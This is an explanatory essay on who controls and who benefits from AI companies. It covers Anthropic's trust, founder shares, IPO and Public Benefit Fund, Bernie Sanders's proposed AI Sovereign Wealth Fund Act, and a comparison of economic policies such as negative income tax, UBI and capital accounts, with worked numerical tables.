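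Anthropic had acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It said the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. It said it allowed such changes because the trust was an experiment and its design might need correcting.

loops looked for this power in the company's charter as it stood before the share offering and did not find it. Under the charter, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement. loops concluded that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public, and called on Anthropic to publish it. This is a reasonable request. Nobody can judge how independent the trustees are without knowing who can dismiss them, and on what vote.

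Gioino reports that Fried, unlike these critics, considers the stockholders' power to end the trust its best feature. Fried calls this power a kill switch, and expects trustees to push the company in a certain direction but back off before investors become angry enough to use it. He thinks this makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's guardians had no such reason to hold back and went too far.

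His argument makes sense if the main danger is reckless trustees. It supports the opposite conclusion if the main danger is investors pushing for an unsafe release, because the trustees would have to back down just when the company needs them. Fried also accepts that the arrangement slows decisions even when it works, and that nobody has tested it under pressure.

The share offering may have changed who can overrule the trustees. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees now hold that power together. Employees other than the founders receive a new class of stock, Class E, which pays nothing and carries a vote only on certain matters. If he is right, the people who can overrule the trustees now include the managers whom the trustees' directors supervise. Employees may care more about the mission than outside investors do, but many of them also own valuable shares,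 and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders' pressure. Anthropic then asked existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

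The result was the founders' controlling share, called Class F. A majority of the seven founders decides how it votes, so four founders who agree can decide any general vote. Lichtenberg explains that if the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary stock. The share disappears once the number of founders in the company that holds it has been below three for 90 days.

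Anthropic described the founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This is a better argument for giving them power than for making it permanent. The expiry rule partly addresses this, but it applies only if the founders leave, not if they stay and change their minds about the mission.

After the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer of the ordinary stock would then need several years to replace even the directors the trust does not choose. Most large American companies have moved to electing all their directors every year.

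Anthropic has also used a Nasdaq exemption for companies controlled by one holder. Under the exemption, the committee that nominates directors does not have to be fully independent, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust controls the board, so a structure meant to keep management in check has also given a manager a role in choosing directors.

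Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on November 19, 2026, CBS News reported. The company had submitted a confidential draft of its filing for the offering on June 1 and published the full version on October 26, with the price and date still blank.

Reports also differ on the company's value and the money raised. The figure in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) roughly fits the $83 offer price, while the higher figure of more than $2 trillion comes from the first day's peak of $114.99. CBS News put the money raised at $81.3 billion, but the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic announced the next day come to about $93.5 billion at the offer price. Banks usually have an option to sell 15 percent more shares in an offering, which probably explains the difference of almost exactly 15 percent.

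### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

The trust gives outsiders some influence over Anthropic but no money. On October 18, a month before the listing, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund to share some of the benefits. According to EconoTimes, the fund would start with 5 percent of the company's shares, and the board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in its value above a baseline. Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline.

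If each rise builds on the last, three of them make the company 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 times as valuable. The fund could then hold 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 percent. In the following table, the company is worth 100 at the baseline, and the board always adds the full amount.

| Rises of 50 percent | Company's value | Fund's share | Fund's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 150 | 7% | 10.5 |
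| 2 | 225 | 9% | 20.3 |
| 3 | 337.5 | 11% | 37.1 |

The fund becomes about 7.4 times as valuable while the company becomes about 3.4 times as valuable. Like the Windfall Clause, the fund could therefore give away a larger share the more the company succeeds. If Anthropic instead measures every step from the original baseline, the third step comes when the company is worth 2.5 times its original value.

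The fund's first 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. If the baseline is close to that price, three rises in the share price would bring the fund to roughly $520 billion with the extra shares, or $237 billion without them. The board can decide not to add any, so more than half of the possible $520 billion depends on a future board adding as many shares as the present one suggests.

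Anthropic says the fund will give it more flexibility and scale. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company gave AI's effect on jobs as an example. It had already committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, but thought that "bolder approaches may be needed". It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, discussed the announcement in the context of the public's increasingly negative reaction to AI. Anthropic may well have been motivated partly by good publicity before a share sale, but people who received the money would still benefit.

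A more serious concern is that the fund is a limited liability company whose only owner is Anthropic. Until the fund pays something out, Anthropic has only moved shares from one part of itself to another. EconoTimes relays two further concerns from AP's reporting. Limited liability companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations do, and Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, said that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

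The OpenAI Foundation is stronger in this respect. It is a charity, so the law restricts what it can do with its assets, and an attorney general can sue if it misuses them. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable role in the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance. It could fix much of the problem by giving outsiders the right to approve the fund's spending and to sue if the company takes the shares back.

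The plan needed stockholders' approval. The October 26 filing already showed the first shares in the fund, which suggests that Anthropic either had that approval or expected no trouble getting it. The fund's shares have no general vote, so the fund gives its eventual beneficiaries no say in the company.

Anthropic also said that roughly 20 percent of its shares would go to the public good, counting the new fund and earlier pledges. The fund accounts for 5 of those 20 percentage points. The founders together own about 10 percent of the company and have pledged 80 percent of that stock, which adds about 8 points. Most of the remaining 7 presumably come from employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares. About half of the employees take part.

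Only the fund's 5 points commit the company to a new public purpose. The founders and employees will mostly choose their own causes, which may do a great deal of good, but a displaced worker has no more claim on this money than on any other rich person's donations. Donors also do not always give up the votes when they give away shares. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

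### What investors would accept

Investors seem to have cared more about profits than about control. OpenAI removed its cap on profits, while its nonprofit kept the formal power to choose the board. Anthropic never capped profits, and investors who bought its shares accepted almost no say in the company. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public purpose might lead some investors to pay less.

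Investors may also have accepted these limits because they did not expect anyone to enforce them. OpenAI's board had tried to use its power in 2023 and failed. Investors might pay much less for a company whose trustees had just delayed its best model for a year.

Investors can also influence a company without holding votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A director who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to consider whether the company could afford to miss those targets.

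Founders seem wary of guardians too. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, both left to start AI companies. Neither gave anyone outside management and the investors the power to overrule them, according to Fried and Reiter's paper.

Replacing the cap with shares also gave OpenAI's foundation a conflict of interest. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the company until investors had received their maximum returns. It now owns about a quarter of the company, and its charitable work depends largely on the share price. If its safety committee blocks an important model, the foundation could lose tens of billions of dollars it had hoped to spend on curing diseases. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they do not have this conflict.

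## The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose how much of their success to share, but Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants Congress to decide. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would give the public half of every large AI company, including half of the votes. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to public spending or payments to citizens.

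### Half of every class of shares

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust as training methods improve. The bill reaches well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies it would affect.

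A company with 100 million shares would have to create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a 10 percent stake in the company would become 5 percent. The company could not refuse by citing its charter or demanding a shareholder vote.

The rule applies separately to each class of stock. SpaceX would have to match Elon Musk's ten-vote shares with new ten-vote shares for the public. Anthropic would apparently have to issue a duplicate of the share that gives its founders 50.1 percent of the general vote.

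Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would owe the fund an equal number.

Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else they do. Afterwards the AI company could not share a director with a non-AI company or enter a joint venture with one. It also could not be "held by any entity" in another line of business, which, read literally, would force Amazon and Google to give up their stakes in Anthropic. Axios compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. Ninety days looks far too short for this. Google's search engine, for example, now answers many questions with a language model, and it is hard to say which part of it is the AI business.

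### Half of the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from names supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from names supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and they could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

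Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026) that half of the seats on every major AI company's board mattered more than the $1,000 payments. The public might get more than half. Large companies usually fill each seat with whoever receives the most votes, and many shareholders never vote. If the fund votes its half of the shares and other shareholders vote four-fifths of theirs, the fund casts 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56 percent, and can fill every seat. Under the bill, the commission must elect as many directors as its shares allow. At a company whose founders hold most of the remaining votes, the result could instead be a tie, and the bill has no rule for breaking one.

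The public's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals do not include earning a good return for the public. The directors could put the goals ahead of profit, and no shareholder could sue them for doing so.

This would give voters control rather than just input, though quite indirectly. They would choose the politicians, who would choose the commissioners, who would choose directors, who would supervise a chief executive. But the commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter, and voters would have more influence over it than they have over the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics of public stakes overlook civic benefits of this kind.

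### Where $700 billion a year would come from

The fund would start with about $7 trillion in shares at current valuations, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Each year it could pay out 5 percent of its average market value, less running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

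Nobody would have a legal right to the $1,030. Congress would have to approve the spending and could put the money towards health care, education or housing instead.

The larger problem is finding the cash. Sanders said the money would come from dividends and that the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But a company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so private shareholders would receive as much as the public. The companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion.

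Whether the companies earn that much depends on how highly investors value their profits. If the fund's half is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total.

| Market value as a multiple of yearly profits | Combined yearly profits | Share of profits needed to pay $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $933 billion | 75% |
| 20 | $700 billion | 100% |
| 30 | $467 billion | 150% |
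| 40 | $350 billion | 200% |

Investors often pay 30 times profits or more for a fast-growing technology company because they expect its profits to rise. At 30 times profits, the companies could hand over everything they earned and still fall a third short, with nothing left for new data centres. As a share of world output, $700 billion is more than eight times what Apple earned in 2018.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the debate, were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill, as Munis pointed out, so most of the cash would have to come from chipmakers and cloud companies. Sanders replied that "we will see what happens", and that the public could not lose money on shares it had received for nothing. His reply answers the worry about losses but does not explain where the money for the cheques would come from.

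Selling shares would raise the money, and the bill may allow it. The bill provides only that no payout "shall require" a sale, which is narrower than the flat ban Sanders described. The LPE Project, which favours the bill, suggests regular sales and borrowing against the shares, and argues that the fund's stake is so large that sales would not weaken its influence. That would be true for a few years. But if the fund sold 5 percent of its holdings every year and received no dividends, its share of each company's stock and votes would fall from 50 to about 30 percent within a decade.

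The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that the companies would keep their value under the new arrangement. If investors expected worse management and the companies lost 30 percent of their value, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and the yearly payment would fall to about $720.

### Smaller stakes and voluntary gifts

Sam Altman proposed public ownership before Sanders did. In a 2021 essay, he suggested that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year to an American Equity Fund, which would distribute cash and stock to every adult, according to *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had also privately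 pitched a government stake to Trump administration officials.

Altman met Sanders in June and told him that he agreed with public ownership but could not support a 50 percent stake. He must object partly to the speed. Under his 2021 plan, yearly contributions of 2.5 percent would have taken about 28 years to transfer half of a company from its original owners. The Equity Fund would also have distributed the shares among millions of adults, who would find it much harder to vote together than a single commission.

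President Trump liked the idea too. He told reporters on June 5 that the American public could essentially become "a partner" in AI companies. His administration had already acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and in 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but they never created one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reported that his remarks surprised some of the companies. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic, according to Semafor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for American children.

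In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of the company, in an arrangement that might extend to Anthropic, Google and Meta. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. A source told Reuters that the administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. In late August, Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) still treated the fund as something Trump might create.

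The difference in scale is clear if every company in Sanders's estimate gives up the same percentage and the fund pays out 5 percent a year.

| Public stake | Value of the shares | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (OpenAI's reported offer) | $700 billion | about $100 |
| 10% (the size of the Intel stake) | $1.4 trillion | about $200 |
| 50% (Sanders's bill) | $7 trillion | about $1,030 |

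Sanders was scornful of the 5 percent version. He told the Associated Press (2026) that people like Altman and Trump might hope to "buy off the public" with it.

Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, prefers to rely on gifts. He has been a leading advocate of Trump Accounts, which are open to any American child under 18. The government deposits $1,000 only for citizens born from 2025 through 2028. Gerstner predicted that businesses and philanthropists would commit more than $100 billion to the accounts within a year, according to Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*. Spread over roughly 70 million children, that would be a one-time payment of about $1,400 each.

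Some donors would rather give shares than cash. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said she would give more than 2 million children one share each, then worth $165 (Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). Roll (2026) described the risk that, with shares in single companies, one child might get the next Nvidia and another the next Enron. Gifts like these also avoid any constitutional dispute, but the donor decides how much to give and to whom.

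### What Norway and Alaska did differently

Sanders presents his fund as a familiar idea. Norway set up a fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue, and it now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, as Zuckerman notes. Alaska has run an oil fund for 50 years and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, so recipients cannot count on a steady income.

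Alaska's fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is about $120,000 per resident, so the 2025 dividend of $1,000 took less than 1 percent of the fund. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per person and would have to pay out about 5 percent to provide the same dividend. Alaska also uses its fund to pay for state services, but the comparison still shows that Sanders expects a larger dividend from each dollar in the fund.

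Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to Sanders's comparison with the two oil funds, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Both funds began with something the government already owned or controlled. A company that pumps public oil pays a royalty for using up an asset that the state can sell only once, and the royalty gives the state no votes in the company.

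Sanders answers that AI is also a public resource, because developers built it from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. This is a reasonable moral claim, but it does not make AI much like oil. Training a model on a book does not use the book up, and much of the training data belongs to particular authors, not to the state.

The funds also carry different risks. Norway invests its oil revenue in small stakes in thousands of companies around the world, so its pensions would survive the end of the oil industry. Sanders's fund would own half of one industry and little else. If AI companies crashed, the payments would shrink just as workers at those companies and their suppliers were losing their jobs. A royalty on AI sales, with the proceeds invested worldwide, would be closer to the Norwegian model. The public would get a safer income but no board seats.

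### Property, investment and relocation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Congress has a broad power to tax, and Sanders has written the transfer as an excise tax, so his defenders can argue that companies would simply be paying a tax in shares instead of cash. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking when the government required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, 47 percent in one year. Newly issued shares differ from crops, but a court would probably want to know why the government must compensate growers for nearly half of a crop but not shareholders for half of a company. A cash tax would be much safer legally, but it would give the public no shareholder votes.

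Critics also expect the bill to discourage investment, and the rule about future shares gives them a strong argument. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund already owns half. The company raises $10 billion from a new investor and is now worth $110 billion. The fund must still own half, or $55 billion, and the investor owns $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion instead of $50 billion. Those owners would agree to raise the money only if they expected it to add at least $20 billion to the company's value. Since the bill taxes new shares but not loans, companies would probably borrow more, which would make them more likely to fail.

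The threshold creates another problem, because a start-up with $190 million in AI sales would have a good reason to stop growing. Sanders could reduce both problems by making the public's share rise gradually with sales and by letting new investment dilute the fund's stake as it would any other shareholder's.

Existing investors include ordinary savers. Seven large technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of the largest US-listed companies, according to Zuckerman. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that follows the index has about $33,000 in those seven. If all of their business counted as AI, this saver would lose nearly $17,000 and would need about 16 years of payments to recover it. The real loss would be smaller, because the tax would spare the companies' non-AI businesses. The plan would still transfer a great deal of wealth to people who have little.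 People with no shares would gain without losing anything, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, says 40 percent of Americans lack access to the stock market.

Columbia Gorge News reports that some analysts predict companies would move abroad. The bill addresses this fairly well. It would treat a foreign buyer of an American AI company as American if the company's old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer, or if the buyer ran the business mainly from the United States and kept at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. The buyer could escape these rules if it had substantial operations in its own country. Moving abroad only on paper would therefore achieve little, but the bill could not stop engineers from founding their next company in London or Singapore.

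### A government that profits from what it regulates

If the government owned a stake in an AI company, it could lose money by restricting that company. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If regulators blocked that company's next model and the company's value fell by 10 percent, a 2 percent stake would lose $6 billion and a 50 percent stake would lose $150 billion. DeHaven argues that a government cannot be neutral towards companies it also buys from, taxes and investigates.

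The government already has some of this conflict, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. The effect on individual voters would also be modest. A $150 billion loss would take about $22 a year off each person's payment, although rules that lowered the whole industry's value by 10 percent would cost each person about $100. The bill partly protects safety decisions by ranking the commission's public goals above profit and forbidding it to rescue failing companies with the fund's money. The smaller stakes that OpenAI and Trump have discussed may be worse in this respect, since nobody has attached such duties to them. Zuckerman warns that AI companies might want a public fund as protection against regulation and competition.

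Other critics worry more about political power than about money. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that deeper government involvement could lead to a social credit system like China's, according to Fortune (2026). The bill would make it harder for a president to exert influence by allowing commissioners to be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. But Congress had given similar protection to members of several independent commissions, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove them while their lawsuits continued.

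The lists of candidates are also a weaker check than Sanders suggests. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker would submit the names, and both may belong to the president's party, although Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The limit of four members per party would still leave that party with a majority. A president who could pressure four commissioners would influence how nearly every major American AI company is run, which is itself a form of power concentration. Giving the minority leaders some of the nominations would strengthen the check.

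Public ownership may also make companies less efficient. According to the Cato Institute, a large majority of finance economists surveyed by the Kent Clark Center thought government stakes harmed companies. The survey covered government stakes in general, and Sanders could accept its finding and still prefer a slower AI industry.

The bill's treatment of foreigners is its weakest point by its own reasoning. Its findings describe AI as the product of humanity's collective intelligence and conclude that the wealth "must benefit humanity", but only people in the United States would be paid. Splitting $350 billion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $43. Sanders could reply that Congress answers to Americans and has to start somewhere. That explains why Americans might come first, but not why a Brazilian novelist whose books helped train a model should get nothing. Proposals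 for international ownership try to address this.

### What Americans told pollsters

The idea is popular, at least in the abstract. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 whether they supported a senator's proposal to make AI companies give half of their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". Support was 69 percent among the 849 people who heard only that a senator had proposed it, and 64 percent among the 841 who heard that the senator was Sanders.

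In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans supported the proposal when the question did not name him. Republican support fell to 48 percent when it did. The overall drop of five points could be chance, because each half of the sample has a margin of error of about four points.

The question probably overstated support, because it did not mention compensation, savers' losses or who would vote the shares, and it gave respondents no option to say they were unsure. When the same survey asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent chose the answer that they did not know enough to have an opinion.

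Support has been lower when polls asked other questions. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,000 adults, 39.9 percent picked a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay for a dividend, which was still the most popular of seven options. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 voters about the federal government taking a significant stake in a private company, and only 23 percent called it appropriate. People seem to like "the American public" as an owner much better than "the federal government", although under Sanders's bill the Treasury would hold the shares for both.

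### After the midterm elections

Sanders introduced the bill without a cosponsor, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed no later action. Roll Call had judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and will take over in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his. He told NPR that success would have to start at the grassroots.

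A Democratic majority would not be enough to pass the bill, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and Trump could veto whatever passed. The Senate can approve some tax and spending measures by a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. A tax payable in shares might qualify, but the board seats, the commission's public goals and the separation of AI businesses probably would not. Congress might therefore find it easier to give the public a share of the benefits than a share of the control.

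Trump might sign something smaller, such as a 5 percent stake held in a national fund or in children's accounts. OpenAI would probably support that too. Sanders would have to decide whether to accept the money without the power to "stand up and say no", which he told reporters Altman's approach lacked.

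## Google DeepMind's comparison of economic policies

A public stake in AI companies is one of many ways to spread the gains from AI. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies that societies could use if AI disrupts the economy. Julian Jacobs is an economist at Google DeepMind, and Alex Imas is its director of AGI economics and a professor at the University of Chicago. How much these policies would have to do depends on how much income moves from workers to the owners of capital, which economists disagree about.

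### From wages to capital

A country's income goes partly to workers, as wages, and partly to the owners of capital (everything productive besides labour, from factories to software). Suppose AI replaces many workers and doubles that income.

| | National income | Wages | Income from capital | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% |
| After | 200 | 60 | 140 | 70% |

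The country is twice as rich, but workers together earn about 8 percent less than before, while the owners earn four times as much. The first line is realistic, since Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put capital's historical share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 percent. The second line is only one possible result. If income rose tenfold and workers kept a fifth of it, their pay would triple.

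A shift in income towards capital would increase inequality because wealth is much more unequal than income. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42 percent had no shares in 2022. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for incomes would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to be higher than 0.75, because poorer families have much of their wealth in their homes, and AI would not make a cheap house more productive.

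### How far the shift could go

The size of the shift depends on how easily companies can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and companies respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. In a standard model, multiplying capital per worker by *m* multiplies the ratio of capital income to wages by *m*^((σ − 1)/σ). Capital's share of income therefore falls as capital per worker grows if σ is below 1, and rises if σ is above 1.

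| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 35% | 35% |
| 2 times | 21% | 43% |
| 10 times | 5% | 63% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 84% |

Trammell and Patel think the past looked more like the middle column. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and each worker earned more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. On these grounds, they dispute the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth has long tended to concentrate unless something interrupts it.

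But Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robotics to make Piketty right about the future. If robots can run and build other robots, adding more of them would not require more workers, so capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their cheap labour more productive. Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich become unusually generous, a steep global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

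In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) agrees that capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 percent but doubts that it would reach 100. Labour would become worthless only if machines were perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people had a comparative advantage. Otherwise, capital would have to keep growing forever for its share to reach 100 percent, but investors would stop adding to it once the return became too low. Albrecht points out that rapid progress makes old machines obsolete, which raises the return investors need. If they want 4 percent a year, a machine that loses 10 percent of its value annually must earn 14 percent, and one that loses 30 percent because better models appear must earn 34 percent.

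People may also prefer a human for some work even when a machine could do it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector", meaning work whose value depends partly on a person doing it. For example, patients might pay as much as before to have a nurse with them, even after a diagnosis has become almost free. Such demand could keep labour's share of income above zero, but it would not help everyone who now drives a lorry or prepares accounts.

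Mowshowitz complained in *Dos Capital* that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated, as they do in this one. Trammell and Patel describe what would happen after full automation, while Albrecht is mostly concerned with the period before it. Either case could leave tens of millions of people short of income, but the choice of tax depends on who is right. If workers still need machines to be productive, a tax that discourages investment in machines also lowers wages.

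Imas considers the wider economy "almost remarkably unchanged" so far, and he expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. If he is right, a programme that starts only when unemployment rises would start too late.

### What each instrument would pay

A couple earns $60,000 a year until one of them loses a job and their earnings fall to $20,000. If we ignore existing taxes and benefits, the main proposals would help them in different ways.

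A negative income tax guarantees a minimum income and reduces the payment as earnings rise. If the guarantee is $24,000 and the government withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned, the couple receives $24,000 − 0.5 × $20,000 = $14,000. Payments stop when earnings reach $48,000.

A universal basic income (UBI) pays everyone the same amount, whatever they earn. A payment of $12,000 per adult would also give the couple $24,000, but they would keep all of it after finding new work. Paying roughly 270 million American adults would cost more than $3 trillion a year, so the government would have to raise taxes.

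Universal capital accounts give people assets instead of a promised payment. If each adult receives shares worth $50,000 that pay 4 percent annually, a couple gets $4,000 a year.

| Scheme | Income if the couple earns $60,000 | If it earns $20,000 | If it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Negative income tax | $60,000 | $34,000 | $24,000 |
| UBI, before any new tax | $84,000 | $44,000 | $24,000 |
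| UBI with a 50 percent tax on earnings | $54,000 | $34,000 | $24,000 |
| Capital accounts | $64,000 | $24,000 | $4,000 |

A negative income tax and a UBI are similar. With a 50 percent tax on earnings, the UBI leaves the couple with the same $34,000, and the two schemes differ only for people who earn more than $48,000. If nobody earned wages any more, they would be identical. Both take half of each extra dollar a low-paid worker earns, which discourages work, though this matters less if little work is available.

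The capital accounts pay the couple less than the UBI would, but the couple also owns $100,000 of shares. The accounts would pay as much as the UBI if AI made those shares and their dividends six times as large, and nothing if the companies failed.

Free access to AI would not add money to any row of the table. It might save the couple the cost of a tutor or a lawyer and help one of them start a business, but they could not pay rent with it, so it is most useful to people who already have an income.

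Taxes on capital or computing only raise money for the other schemes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish between the normal return to capital, which is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, and economic rent, which is anything above that. Suppose investors need $8 million a year to build a data centre, and it earns $20 million. The extra $12 million is rent, and the government could tax even 90 percent of it without stopping the project. A 70 percent tax on the whole $20 million would leave the investors $6 million, so they would not build it. In practice, tax officials would struggle to separate the two, because a large profit may be the reward for a risky investment of a kind that usually fails.

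Computing is easier to measure, since large data centres are hard to hide. But a tax on computing charges a cancer researcher and a company replacing its accountants at the same rate, and it gives developers a reason to build abroad.

### The recommendation and how the researchers reached it

Jacobs and Imas judged policies by how they affect welfare and resilience, how much agency and democratic power they give people, how feasible they are, and how durable they are across scenarios. These criteria can conflict. Cash would quickly improve the couple's welfare but give them no influence over AI companies, whereas a public fund with votes might give them some influence, but only after years of litigation. Durability matters because governments have to choose policies before they know how far automation will go. A hiring subsidy, for instance, is useful only while employers still want to hire.

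A Google DeepMind paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses twenty-four labour, welfare and tax measures in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, together with government support for selected industries.

In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much worse its result is than the best result available in the same circumstances. The following scores, out of ten, are invented to illustrate this.

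| Policy | Score if disruption is mild | Score if it is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Generous UBI | 3 | 9 | 5 |

The negative income tax has the smallest possible regret, although it is not the best policy in either case. For someone 90 percent sure of severe disruption, the UBI is still the better choice, with an expected score of 8.4 against 7.

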